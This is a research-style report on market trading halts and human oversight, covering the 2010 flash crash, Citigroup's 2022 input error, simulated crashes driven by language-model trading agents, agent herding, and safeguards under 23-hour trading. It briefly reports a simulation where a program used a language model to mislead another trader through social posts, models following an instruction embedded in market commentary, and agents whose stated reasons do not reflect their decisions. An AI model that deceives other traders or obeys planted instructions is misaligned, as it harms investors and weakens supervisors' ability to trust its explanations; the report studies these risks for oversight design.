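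Over the following summer, SEC staff interviewed market makers, brokers, fund managers and high-frequency firms about that afternoon. People at these firms had first wanted to know whether the prices on their screens were real or came from faulty data. They also checked their losses, position limits and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some worried that exchanges would later cancel trades, which could leave a firm with a purchase but not the sale meant to offset it. Because so many prices had fallen together, others feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

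Many firms then decided to trade less or not at all. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares they traded. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, were down 23% and, a minute later, 36%. Berman was struck that buyers across the whole market didn't come up with $25 million for the shares when they were down 23%. The shares rose more than 25% over the next five minutes.

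The caution was sensible for each firm, but it badly hurt anyone whose order reached the market while the firms were checking, and some orders traded at a penny. By about 3 p.m. people had verified their data and systems, buyers and sellers had returned, and most prices were back to normal. This deliberation seems to have helped, but it took about a quarter of an hour, and the share market stayed open throughout.

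Letting firms check their data while trading is stopped is a better argument for pausing a market than the five-second pause in Chicago. If ten market makers each need four minutes to check their data, an open market will have hardly any buyers while they do it. A five-minute pause lets all ten finish before anyone trades, though a firm that needs ten minutes would still be missing when trading resumed. Berman made a similar point about private pauses that began at different times and worked in different ways, and he presented the new single-stock pauses as a partial remedy.

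The interviews are the best available account of what people do when their systems stop, though the firms had an obvious reason to describe their withdrawal as prudence. The interviews also show that people confirmed only that their own data were sound and that they could afford to trade. They didn't learn what had caused the crash, and they didn't need to. The SEC itself took three months to assemble the share-trading records. In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing that they said had contributed to it, and he later pleaded guilty.

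Someone supervising an AI agent may have time during a pause to check whether the agent is working from correct prices, but probably not to find out why everyone is selling.

### Five minutes or ninety

If people use a pause to work out what news means, longer pauses should leave markets calmer. *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) studied halts that Nasdaq called because of company news. For a period before trading resumed, dealers could post the prices at which they would buy and sell, but couldn't trade. This period lasted five minutes when a share reopened the same day and 90 minutes when it reopened the next day.

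After the five-minute version of the halt, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. After the 90-minute version, the change in spreads was too small to distinguish from chance, and volatility rose much less. Christie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that traders exchanged more information during the longer halts and so were less uncertain afterwards.

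The extra 85 minutes of posting prices may explain only part of this large difference, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that five minutes is far too short after important news. The shares that reopened the next day had also been closed overnight, which gave investors a whole evening to read the announcement and talk to analysts. The halts could also have differed from the start, for instance if companies tended to release different kinds of news late in the day. And the news itself would have caused some of the ninefold rise.

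Hautsch and Horvath found that prices after sharp rises settled within a minute of a pause, which seems to contradict the previous result. The two results are compatible if the pauses have different causes. An automatic pause often follows a brief shortage of orders, which more orders can fix quickly. A news halt begins with uncertainty about what a company is worth. An exchange can't always tell which cause is behind a price jump, so any fixed length will be too long for some pauses and too short for others.

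Even the 90-minute result doesn't show that people were deliberating in the way oversight requires, because dealers can agree on a price without anyone examining why a particular seller is selling.

### When the New York floor closed

Human brokers still handle some orders on the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor, which makes it possible to measure what they contribute. On 18 March 2020 the exchange's owner announced that the floor would close because several employees had tested positive for Covid-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). All trading was electronic from 23 March, and the floor began to reopen on 26 May.

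In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, a difference-in-differences study, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) compared New York shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor, before and after the New York floor closed. Spreads and pricing errors rose in the New York shares relative to the Nasdaq shares. University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the rise in pricing errors at 2% to 6%, so an average error of 10 cents would have grown to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents.

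The Federal Reserve complicated this comparison by announcing major new support for credit markets on the day the floor closed. That support may have affected New York's banks and industrial companies differently from Nasdaq's technology companies. To find out how the floor mattered, Brogaard and his co-authors also examined two partial reopenings that worked differently. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch said in the university's release that the floor also matters because clients can give a broker some discretion in handling an order.

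But the closure took away more than human judgement. Floor brokers could send orders to the closing auction after everyone else's deadline. Until 3:55 p.m. they also had information about the auction that ordinary investors couldn't see, according to an earlier version of *Vestigial Tails?*. The published version found that the late orders made closing prices worse. Price changes in New York's closing auction were more likely to reverse than on Nasdaq, and evidence from the floor's closure suggested that the late orders were responsible. Roesch, by contrast, said auction quality had deteriorated without the floor. The two studies may be measuring different things, but their disagreement makes it harder to apply the floor result to halts, because trading resumes through an auction.

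The study can't show whether human brokers made the reopenings go better, because all four market-wide halts of March 2020 happened while the floor was open, the last of them five days before it closed. It therefore compares mostly ordinary trading with and without floor brokers. Those brokers were also trading for clients, often with the help of algorithms, rather than supervising someone else's machine and deciding whether to switch it off. The study is decent evidence that people still have information that trading programs lack. That information is of some use to a supervisor, but the study doesn't show whether a supervisor could use it in five minutes.

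### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London made one of the largest input errors on record despite being under no time limit. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but, according to the FCA, typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the order came to about $444 billion.

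The trader did check the size, but a data feed had failed and the software had replaced the missing index price with minus one. The box the trader looked at therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which was close enough to the expected figure. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the software allowed a person to override. Limits that nobody could override had already removed $248 billion of orders when another window gave the value of the rest as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

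Reading 711 warnings at one a second would take almost 12 minutes, and it might not have helped. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, explains in its notice on the case that the data feed had failed, so this warning showed only that the value couldn't be found.

Citigroup's computers began selling at 8:56:40, and within five minutes an index of European shares was down just over 4% from its previous close. The team that usually watched for such problems was on planned leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't pass them on. Its staff noticed the market falling but didn't at first realise that their own firm was selling. They telephoned other trading desks, read the news and answered clients' questions about the drop.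 A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, received no answer and tried again four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking a different system, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the error cost it $48 million. The two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

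It is unclear whether a pause would have helped. If every exchange involved had stopped trading for five minutes when the index had fallen 4%, trading would have resumed at about 9:06:40, just before the trader looked at the other system. The halt might have prompted the trader to look sooner. It might equally have given the covering desk five more minutes to search the news for the cause, which was in the desk's own building.

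The error also casts doubt on having a person approve each trade as a safeguard. A person approved this order twice, even though the second screen showed the correct total. A private customer who taps "approve" on an AI agent's tenth suggestion of the day probably won't read more carefully.

### Supervising reliable machines

Research on other automated systems suggests that Citigroup's staff weren't unusually careless. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the part they do worst. They have to watch for rare failures and then take over, using skills that have faded from disuse.

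*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people monitor an automated system. Volunteers carried out several simulated flight tasks by hand while the system dealt with engine faults. They missed more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. They were good at catching failures when monitoring was their only task. A person supervising 20 usually competent AI agents is in much the same position as the busy volunteers.

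People who take over quickly may also need more time to regain full control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator could need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control from an automated car. Similarly, someone can switch off a trading agent in a second or two, but working out what to do with, say, 30 half-finished positions takes longer, and the market may reopen in the meantime.

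*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI at the task and to reduce it when the AI was better. This suggests that a supervisor is most useful when she has information the agent lacks, such as that a press release is forged. She may do harm if she overrides an agent simply because its trade looks strange.

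None of these experiments involved trading halts, most did not involve real money, and professional traders may do better than volunteers. Still, the experiments give little evidence that people who have been only half watching a market will supervise well as soon as it stops.

### Which steps a pause helps

The evidence is fairly discouraging on whether a pause would help supervisors notice that their own agents are at fault. In 2010, firms' staff knew at once that something was wrong because their own systems had stopped. Citigroup's covering desk saw the whole market fall and looked for causes other than its own orders. A market pause is more like the market-wide fall than the stopped systems, because a supervisor can see from it that a price has moved but not that her agent moved it. Brokers could help by alerting every customer whose agent had just traded the paused share.

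Extra time helps people understand a problem mainly when they can answer their questions from their own records. During the 2010 flash crash, 15 minutes was enough for firms to verify their data. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes but misread the fault in their own system and made it worse. A readable agent log may therefore matter more than whether a pause lasts five minutes or 15.

Even people who understand enough to decide can take a long time to do so. In the nickel case, the chief executive thought the market was disorderly more than two hours before trading stopped. People who are unsure commonly withdraw from the market, as they did in 2010. A supervisor who can't explain what her agent is doing will probably switch it off. That protects her own money, but if thousands of owners do the same during one pause, they also remove the agents that would have bought when trading reopened.

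The evidence most favours pauses when people need time to carry out a decision. Citigroup's trader knew something was wrong at about 9:07 and needed roughly three more minutes to find the order and cancel it. At that morning's average rate, the firm sold another $300 million of shares in that time. If trading had been stopped for those three minutes, the failed attempts to cancel would have cost nothing.

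## How AI agents behave around a halt

Evidence about how AI trading agents behave around a halt comes almost entirely from simulations, because researchers can't tell which real orders came from agents. The most direct test is a flash-crash experiment by Wang and Saxena, who simulated hundreds of agents trading with and without the US single-stock pause. After a false news report, the pause never started. In a crash with another cause, the pause started, but the agents still made the fall worse.

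### How three models traded one holding

Wang and Saxena first tested how language models trade a single holding. They showed gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash a snapshot of a share's recent prices and an account that held 300 of the shares, then asked each model to buy, sell or hold. Some snapshots also contained a false, unsourced report of trouble at the company. The 108 snapshots covered every combination of nine price changes, three companies, a new or losing position, and the presence or absence of the report. Each model answered every snapshot three times.

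DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all 300 shares in one order. Without the report, the models behaved less alike. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if the position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

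The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes. Luna held in 318 of its 324 answers to two of them, nearly always on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of its answers to one well-known hoax, apparently because it recalled the original event rather than judging the claim. When the researchers replaced a famous name with a job title, it sold in 96%. A longer pause could help an agent that waits for confirmation, provided it can look for some, but would do little for one that treats any unfamiliar report as true.

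### Four hundred agents in one share

Wang and Saxena then fed these choices into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent holds 300 shares and takes 240 seconds per decision, the time the researchers had measured for TradingAgents, a published design in which several agents discuss each trade. The agents start at different moments, so their orders arrive over about four minutes. The agents trade against "value traders", simulated investors who know what the stock is worth and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

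That rule makes the size of a crash fairly easy to predict. If a program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the value traders will buy all of them once the price is $2.50 too low. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%. A larger program, modelled on the 2010 flash crash, sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The value traders will buy that many once the price is about $9.17 too low, and in the simulation it fell 9.2%.

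Without any agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents that traded like DeepSeek, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs, and with 200 such agents it did so in 92% of runs. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents followed.

Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares, the same number the smaller program sold, but they sell them in about four minutes instead of ten. If the sales arrived evenly, the price would have to fall $6.25. The average fall was about 9.6%, because the orders arrive in blocks of 300 and each sale moves the price further as volatility rises. The price recovered within minutes. By then the agents had sold 63% of their owners' shares at least 5% below what they were worth, and the owners had lost 5.2% compared with keeping their shares.

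Agents could also deepen a crash they hadn't started. In the crash modelled on 2010, 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek increased the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, the largest increase among the three models. These agents sold when they saw a falling price and a loss, which lowered the price that the next agents saw. Agents that traded like Gemini increased the fall to 10.8%. Those that traded like Luna made no difference, because Luna didn't trade on price changes alone.

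### Why the pause never started

The simulated pause followed the Limit Up-Limit Down rule for large companies, which sets a 5% band around the five-minute average price and requires a 15-second wait before a pause. Wang and Saxena simulated the false report 300 times with 200 or 400 agents, and no run triggered a pause.

The cause is the moving average. Suppose a share has been steady at $100 and then falls evenly by D dollars over four minutes. The five-minute average now covers one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of 100 − D/2:

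average = (1 × 100 + 4 × (100 − D/2)) ÷ 5 = 100 − 0.4D

When the price has fallen from 100 to 100 − D, the lower edge of the band is 95% of 100 − 0.4D, or 95 − 0.38D. The price reaches that edge when 0.62D = 5, a fall of about 8.1%.

The same calculation gives about 5.5% for a fall that takes one minute and 9.5% for one that takes five. A band that seems to stop trading after a 5% drop can therefore allow nearly twice that if the selling is spread over five minutes.

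With 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek, the simulated price fell 8.2% on average, close to the 8.1% in this simple case. The band seems to have limited the fall a little, since the price fell 9.6% without it, but the owners still lost 4.8%. The price never stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, so nobody supervising an agent would have received a warning or any time to act.

The slow agents that could make the most use of a pause are also less likely to get one, because orders spread over four minutes lower the average price along with the current price.

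### When the pause did start

In the crash modelled on 2010, selling was fast enough to trigger the pause about twice per run. Adding 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek increased the fall from 9.2% to 12.9% with the pause in place, and to 17.3% without it. The pause therefore removed more than half of the extra fall caused by the agents.

The pause had this effect without any human oversight. While trading was stopped, the large selling program stopped and the agents' orders waited in a queue. Nobody cancelled an order, changed an agent's instructions or switched an agent off. The 12.9% is therefore an estimate of what a pause achieves when nobody intervenes. If owners had cancelled some of the waiting orders, the fall would presumably have been smaller still, though it is unclear how many owners would have had to do so.

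The simulation may also understate how well the pause works, because Wang and Saxena don't describe a reopening auction. Without one, buyers would have had no published imbalance to respond to, and that response is central to Greenwald and Stein's case for halts.

### What worked better than the pause

Wang and Saxena tested three controls outside the language model. An order freeze stops agents from placing new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall in price. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, and caps its holding at 300 shares. A source check lets an agent act on a report only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek.

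| Control | After the false report | In the crash modelled on 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Market without agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The order freeze works because it is very sensitive and starts quickly, without waiting for a language model to finish reasoning. It starts when the price falls within a minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation. With the simulation's settings, that is a fall of roughly 0.2%, which two agents could cause by selling in the same minute. Because the rest of the market keeps trading, the freeze is in effect a temporary kill switch for agents. It gives their owners ten minutes to investigate instead of five.

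That sensitivity causes false alarms. In a calm hour, the freeze was triggered an average of 0.6 times with 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek and 2.4 times with 400 that traded like Gemini. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini group would be unable to place orders for about 24 minutes of that hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced the Gemini group's average to 1.5 freezes and still kept each crash close to its size without agents. Real share prices jump more often than prices in this simulation, which uses smooth random noise, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice.

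Loss limits helped only if they stopped the agent from trading. When the limit instead sold the agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their limits, which forced more sales. In the crash modelled on 2010, this happened in all 150 runs even with the order freeze in place, because the forced sales bypassed it. Stop-loss orders that owners set to protect themselves overnight can therefore, when there are many of them, cause the losses they were meant to prevent.

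The source check had no effect in the crash where agents were reacting to prices. It can also fail if a second outlet copies the first. When the check missed half of the 400 agents, the false report still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

The crash modelled on 2010 deepened to 35.9% when agents took 60 seconds per decision instead of 240, because they sold again before the value traders had absorbed the earlier sales. With the order freeze and loss limits, the fall was 9.2% at either speed. A faster agent might therefore make more decisions during a pause, but it could also do much more damage before the pause began.

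Brokers and algorithmic trading firms already have legal duties to limit and stop trading. Yet none of the 15 academic designs for AI trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven have public code, but none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The designs are research prototypes that can't place real orders. If someone connected one to a brokerage account, the broker's checks would still apply.

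### How far these results carry over

The agents in the simulation have much larger holdings than most private customers' agents. At $100 a share, each holds $30,000, while Robinhood's agent accounts held at most about $1,700 on average. Matching the 400 agents' combined $12 million would take about 7,000 average Robinhood accounts, all fully invested in the same stock.

The simulated share is also thinly traded. When Wang and Saxena made the market five times deeper, they needed 1,500 agents to crash it in every run. They point out that this is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same share on one model's decisions.

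The risk of a crash also depended on the agents' timing. The agents started at different moments, but they all took 240 seconds per decision. When each agent instead had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the false report crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Varying the cycles therefore raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not eliminate the risk. Giving agents different investing styles had a similar effect. The market then crashed in 4% of runs with 200 agents, but still crashed in every run with 400.

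One objection is that the agents follow a table of earlier answers and don't really respond to the crash. To test this, Luna made each agent's decisions live in the ten minutes after the false report, using over 10,000 separate calls. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400, the same as with the table.

A more serious limitation is that the price always returns to the share's true value, so an agent that cannot sell into a crash has little chance of making a mistake. The researchers also tested true bad news that cut the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price roughly 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held. But the value fell once and then stayed constant. If bad news kept arriving, as it did in March 2020, a freeze could trap owners who were right to sell.

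The value traders are also unusually dependable because, unlike real firms in 2010, they never stop to check their data. With half as many value traders, the crash modelled on 2010 reached 31.6% at 400 agents.

### Whether AI agents herd

The simulated crashes depend on agents selling together. Laboratory studies of herding seem to disagree about how likely that is, partly because they define herding differently.

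Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used four language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models followed their own clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They based at most 9% of their decisions on others' trades, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the researchers told the models how to maximise profit, they followed others when this was profitable, though still not readily.

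This is encouraging evidence that agents may not copy one another. But the experiment gives each agent its own information, while real agents often read the same news. Two agents that ignore each other can still sell at the same moment because they draw the same conclusion from the same report.

That second kind of herding may get worse as models improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading situations and split each model's trades into the part that pushed the price towards the asset's value and the remainder. The remainders were more alike among more capable models, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. The comparison covers only 21 pairs drawn from the seven models, so the pattern could change with a wider selection.

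If N agents trade at once, and the second part of each agent's trading has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with the other agents', the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. For 100 agents, the variance is about 0.0101 with the measured correlation, almost 50 times the 0.00021 it would be if the agents were independent. A broker that offers customers several models may therefore get little protection from the variety.

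Similar trading isn't always harmful. In the same researchers' simulated market, prices followed the asset's value more closely as language models replaced random traders. The result reversed when all the models read commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than the displayed estimate. In a market with only these models, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders. But the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measures how readily the models follow instructions.

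Misleading information could come from another agent. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader that relied on the feed, raising its own profit by about 50%.

These results suggest that a pause could give a company time to deny a false report, and agents that had all believed the report might then all correct their orders before the reopening auction. A pause without new information would leave them with the same reason to sell, which fits what Magnani and Munro found with people.

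Adoni found differences between models in real-money contests, which suggest that agents may not herd, but ordinary trading provides little evidence of how they would behave in a sudden crash, when many may react to the same news. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether herding by agents increases under stress. The *AI Agent Observability in Finance* survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to agents' live trading.

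A broker that approves an agent after testing it alone may not know how it will behave among other agents. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60, where higher forecasts raised the price. Some of the 15 models kept the price near 60 and others produced bubbles. In mixed groups, the same set-up could produce a stable market in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Advanced models that traded sensibly among themselves began to follow trends when other agents did, which could increase both their profits and the market's volatility.

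### What agents do with time to think

The experiments in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) give some idea of how AI agents might use a pause, although they included no halts. Twenty agents traded in a series of auctions that worked much like reopening auctions. Before each auction, every agent reviewed past prices, wrote down its plans and lessons, and forecast future prices.

The asset paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so the asset was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout. The agents had enough information to calculate this and could think before every trade. Prices still rose well above 14 on average before falling back, as they often do in similar experiments with people.

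Pricing accuracy varied widely between models, although an earlier study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), had found that language models mostly kept prices close to value. With DeepSeek V3, the price stayed almost exactly at the asset's value of 14. With GPT-4o Mini, it was typically off by about 10, or more than 70% of that value. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did about as badly, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B was nearly perfect. A model update could therefore change how an agent trades after a halt, even if its owner changes nothing.

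Agents expected recent price moves to continue. In Ouyang and Sui's estimates, a 10% rise in the latest round added about six percentage points to the return agents expected over the next ten rounds. The same estimate implies that a 10% fall would lower that expected return by as much. A halt starts just after a sharp move, so after a fall, agents that reviewed recent prices during the halt might return more inclined to sell.

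The agents also tended to sell assets that had risen since they bought them and keep those that had fallen, a common human bias called the disposition effect. This would make them less likely to sell after a crash. But in Wang and Saxena's test, DeepSeek sold mainly when its holding was already losing money. The two studies used different models and instructions, so it is hard to predict which tendency would dominate when trading resumes.

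Agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than people usually do. A private investor who expects a fall may put off selling, and that delay slows a crash. An agent doesn't delay in this way, so if it forecasts a fall during a pause, it is likely to place a sell order as soon as the exchange accepts one.

The agents' written plans helped predict their trades. When a plan leaned towards buying, the agent was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next round than when the plan was neutral. A supervisor could read these plans during a pause and cancel orders that worried her, but she couldn't rely on the plans completely. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a study of how wealth-management agents might all sell at once, cites research showing that trading agents' stated reasons don't always reflect what drives their decisions.

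Prompts that told every agent to pay less attention to price trends and more to the asset's value also made bubbles significantly smaller, while prompts that encouraged trend-following made them larger. Rewriting a prompt takes seconds, so an owner could do it during a five-minute pause. But the researchers gave every agent the same prompt before trading began. Nobody knows whether changing prompts during a crash would work, or how many owners would have to do it to affect the price.

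### Replanning during a halt

No published simulation seems to let language-model agents revise their plans while trading is stopped. In Wang and Saxena's market, orders wait during the halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* uses agents with fixed rules, which cannot place or cancel orders during the halt. In that model, the halt limits the price fall because the period of erroneous orders ends while trading is stopped. A real AI agent with a fault might still be faulty when trading resumes.

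*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) comes a little closer. Its simulated market stops matching trades for five seconds after a price falls 1.3% in a single second, while orders build up. But this pause, like the real five-second pause in 2010, ends long before a slow agent can decide anything.

In laboratory markets with trading halts, including Magnani and Munro's, participants traded for themselves and had no agents to supervise. To test oversight, researchers would need to stop the market, show participants what their agents had planned, and record whether the participants changed or cancelled the right orders before trading resumed.

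*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can use time before a decision to gather evidence. It puts an agent in charge of a simulated market that is about to crash. The agent must choose between reducing traders' borrowing and providing emergency liquidity, and it can first try both in a separate copy of the market. The researchers then run every option in the target market to measure how far the agent's choice fell short of the best one. In an exploratory comparison, all four AI systems tested made better choices on average when they could experiment first.

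That suggests an exchange or central bank could spend the 15-minute halt simulating different responses, a use the 1988 reformers couldn't have considered. It would need a reliable model of the market before the halt began. The agent in *CrashGym* also acts as the authority managing the crash, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary trading agents would use a pause well.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has announced a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank (*Project Logos*, 2026). It will compare asset managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. According to a poster for the project, it will also examine how agents amplify stress and explore ways to influence their behaviour.

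The Bank of England is particularly interested in herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Project Logos could help fill the gap in evidence about agents under stress. But it studies how managers divide money between investments over time, and its published aims don't mention trading halts or human intervention during them.

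## What round-the-clock trading changes for human intervention

A closed market stops both people and machines from trading. Someone who hears at 11 p.m. that a company's main factory has burned down can't sell its shares if no market is open. Supporters of round-the-clock trading therefore argue that longer hours give people more control.

### The case for staying open

Exchanges make this argument mainly on behalf of investors in Asia, whose working day falls during New York's night. Nasdaq told its regulator that its market was closed when many of them were most likely to trade, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). Nasdaq also wants traders to be able to respond to events in real time, CBS News' *Stock trading is expanding to 23 hours a day* (2026) reports. Cboe's *Expanding Market Access* (2026) describes record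 overnight trading in the exchange group's index options, as investors changed their positions when news broke. Exchanges earn fees from this trading, but some customers agree with them. A spokesperson for Samsung Securities, a Korean broker, told GARP (2023), an association of risk managers, that overnight trading had let clients respond to problems before the US market opened.

Risk also builds up while a market is closed. GARP cites a study of a large S&P 500 fund that lost about 11% during regular trading hours in the first half of 2022 and another 10% overnight. Investors who traded only in regular hours couldn't react to almost half of that fall as it happened. With longer hours, the investors in Hong and Wang's model would have less reason to cut their hedges every afternoon.

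A continuous market would also give officials prices at weekends. In March 2023 US officials had to wait until Monday to learn that their weekend rescue hadn't reassured investors about First Republic. If the shares had been trading on Sunday morning, officials might have learned this while they could still change the plan, though a collapsing price might also have started the next run.

*Nocturnal Trading* (Eaton, Shkilko and Werner, 2025) provides the best academic evidence on overnight trading. It covers January to May 2024, when nearly all overnight trading took place on Blue Ocean, a private platform. About 10% of the price discovery in the most regularly traded securities happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The share was about 4% for US companies, over 20% for foreign companies, and almost 24% for funds that hold assets such as gold and government bonds. The price changes didn't reverse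 for at least 90 days, which suggests that overnight traders were acting on real information rather than just copying one another.

If closures delayed a lot of trading until the market reopened, Sunday evening should be the busiest night of the week. The exchange operator MEMX says in *After-Hours Trading Trends; New Non-Penny Options Market Share Record* that Sundays are often busier. But Eaton and colleagues found that trading in early 2024 was spread almost evenly across the week.

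### Twenty-three hours a day

Since 6 December 2026, five US exchange groups have opened at 9 p.m. Eastern Time on Sunday and closed at 8 p.m. on Friday, with an hour's break at 8 p.m. from Monday to Thursday. This increases weekly trading from 80 hours to 115. The weekend closure has shrunk only from 56 hours to 49. Most of the lost closing time comes from the four weeknights, when people used to have eight hours without trading and now have one.

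Exchanges use the break for maintenance, testing and events such as share splits. TechSpot's *Wall Street goes (almost) always-on* (2026) cites a brokerage firm as saying that the industry now has one hour for work that used to have eight. Suppose a firm finds a fault in its trading program at 7:30 p.m. and needs three hours to repair and test it. Under the old timetable, it would have finished five and a half hours before the exchanges opened, but now it finishes an hour and a half into the next session.

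Overnight trading is still very small. KSL's *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* puts it at 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021. Foreign accounts make up about 37% of overnight share volume, according to TechSpot, and more than three-quarters of equity traders in one survey opposed the longer hours. In Randall's *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (2026), Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers called the change an "evolutionary, not a revolutionary, development" because private platforms had offered overnight trading for years.

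### Which safeguards work at night

The familiar circuit breakers apply during only six and a half of the 23 daily trading hours. Exchanges have written a separate, much looser rule for the night, and the hours between those two periods have no price bands.

| Safeguard | Regular hours (9:30 a.m.–4 p.m.) | Early and late hours (4–9:30 a.m., 4–8 p.m.) | Overnight (9 p.m.–4 a.m.) |
|---|---|---|---|
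| Price band | Usually 5% or 10%, moving with recent prices | None | Usually 20%, fixed for the night |
| Automatic single-stock pause | Five minutes, with possible extensions | None | None |
| Market-wide halt | After falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | None under the 2025 rules | None under the 2025 rules |

Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each share's overnight band depends on two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade at 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and drops to $90 by 7:45 p.m. after bad results, its overnight band runs from $72 to $120, so it could fall 28% from its close before reaching the lower limit.

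Low-priced shares can move by an even larger percentage, because the band must extend at least $3 either side of the closing price for any share that closes at $1 or more. A share that closes at $5 can trade between $2 and $8. For funds that use borrowing to multiply an index's moves, the percentage is multiplied by the same factor, so a fund that triples the index's moves has a 60% band.

When a price reaches the edge of the band, trading continues inside it without a pause, so someone supervising an AI agent gets neither an automatic alarm nor time to think. In Wang and Saxena's two main simulated crashes, prices fell by an average of 9.6% and 17.3%, both within a 20% band.

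Exchanges estimate from Blue Ocean's data that the band would affect about one security a night and less than 0.1% of volume, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). They plan to replace the band in 2027 with ones that move during the night and may be narrower.

Trading on the night before Monday 7 April 2025, when shares were falling because of tariffs, shows why it makes sense to move the band. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (Griffiths, 2025), a paper for MEMX, reports that Nvidia traded between 5.3% and 10% below its evening reference price that night, a range of only 4.7 percentage points. A moving band could have followed the price down and still caught a sudden error. But a moving band can also follow a price down too closely, as one did after the false report in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

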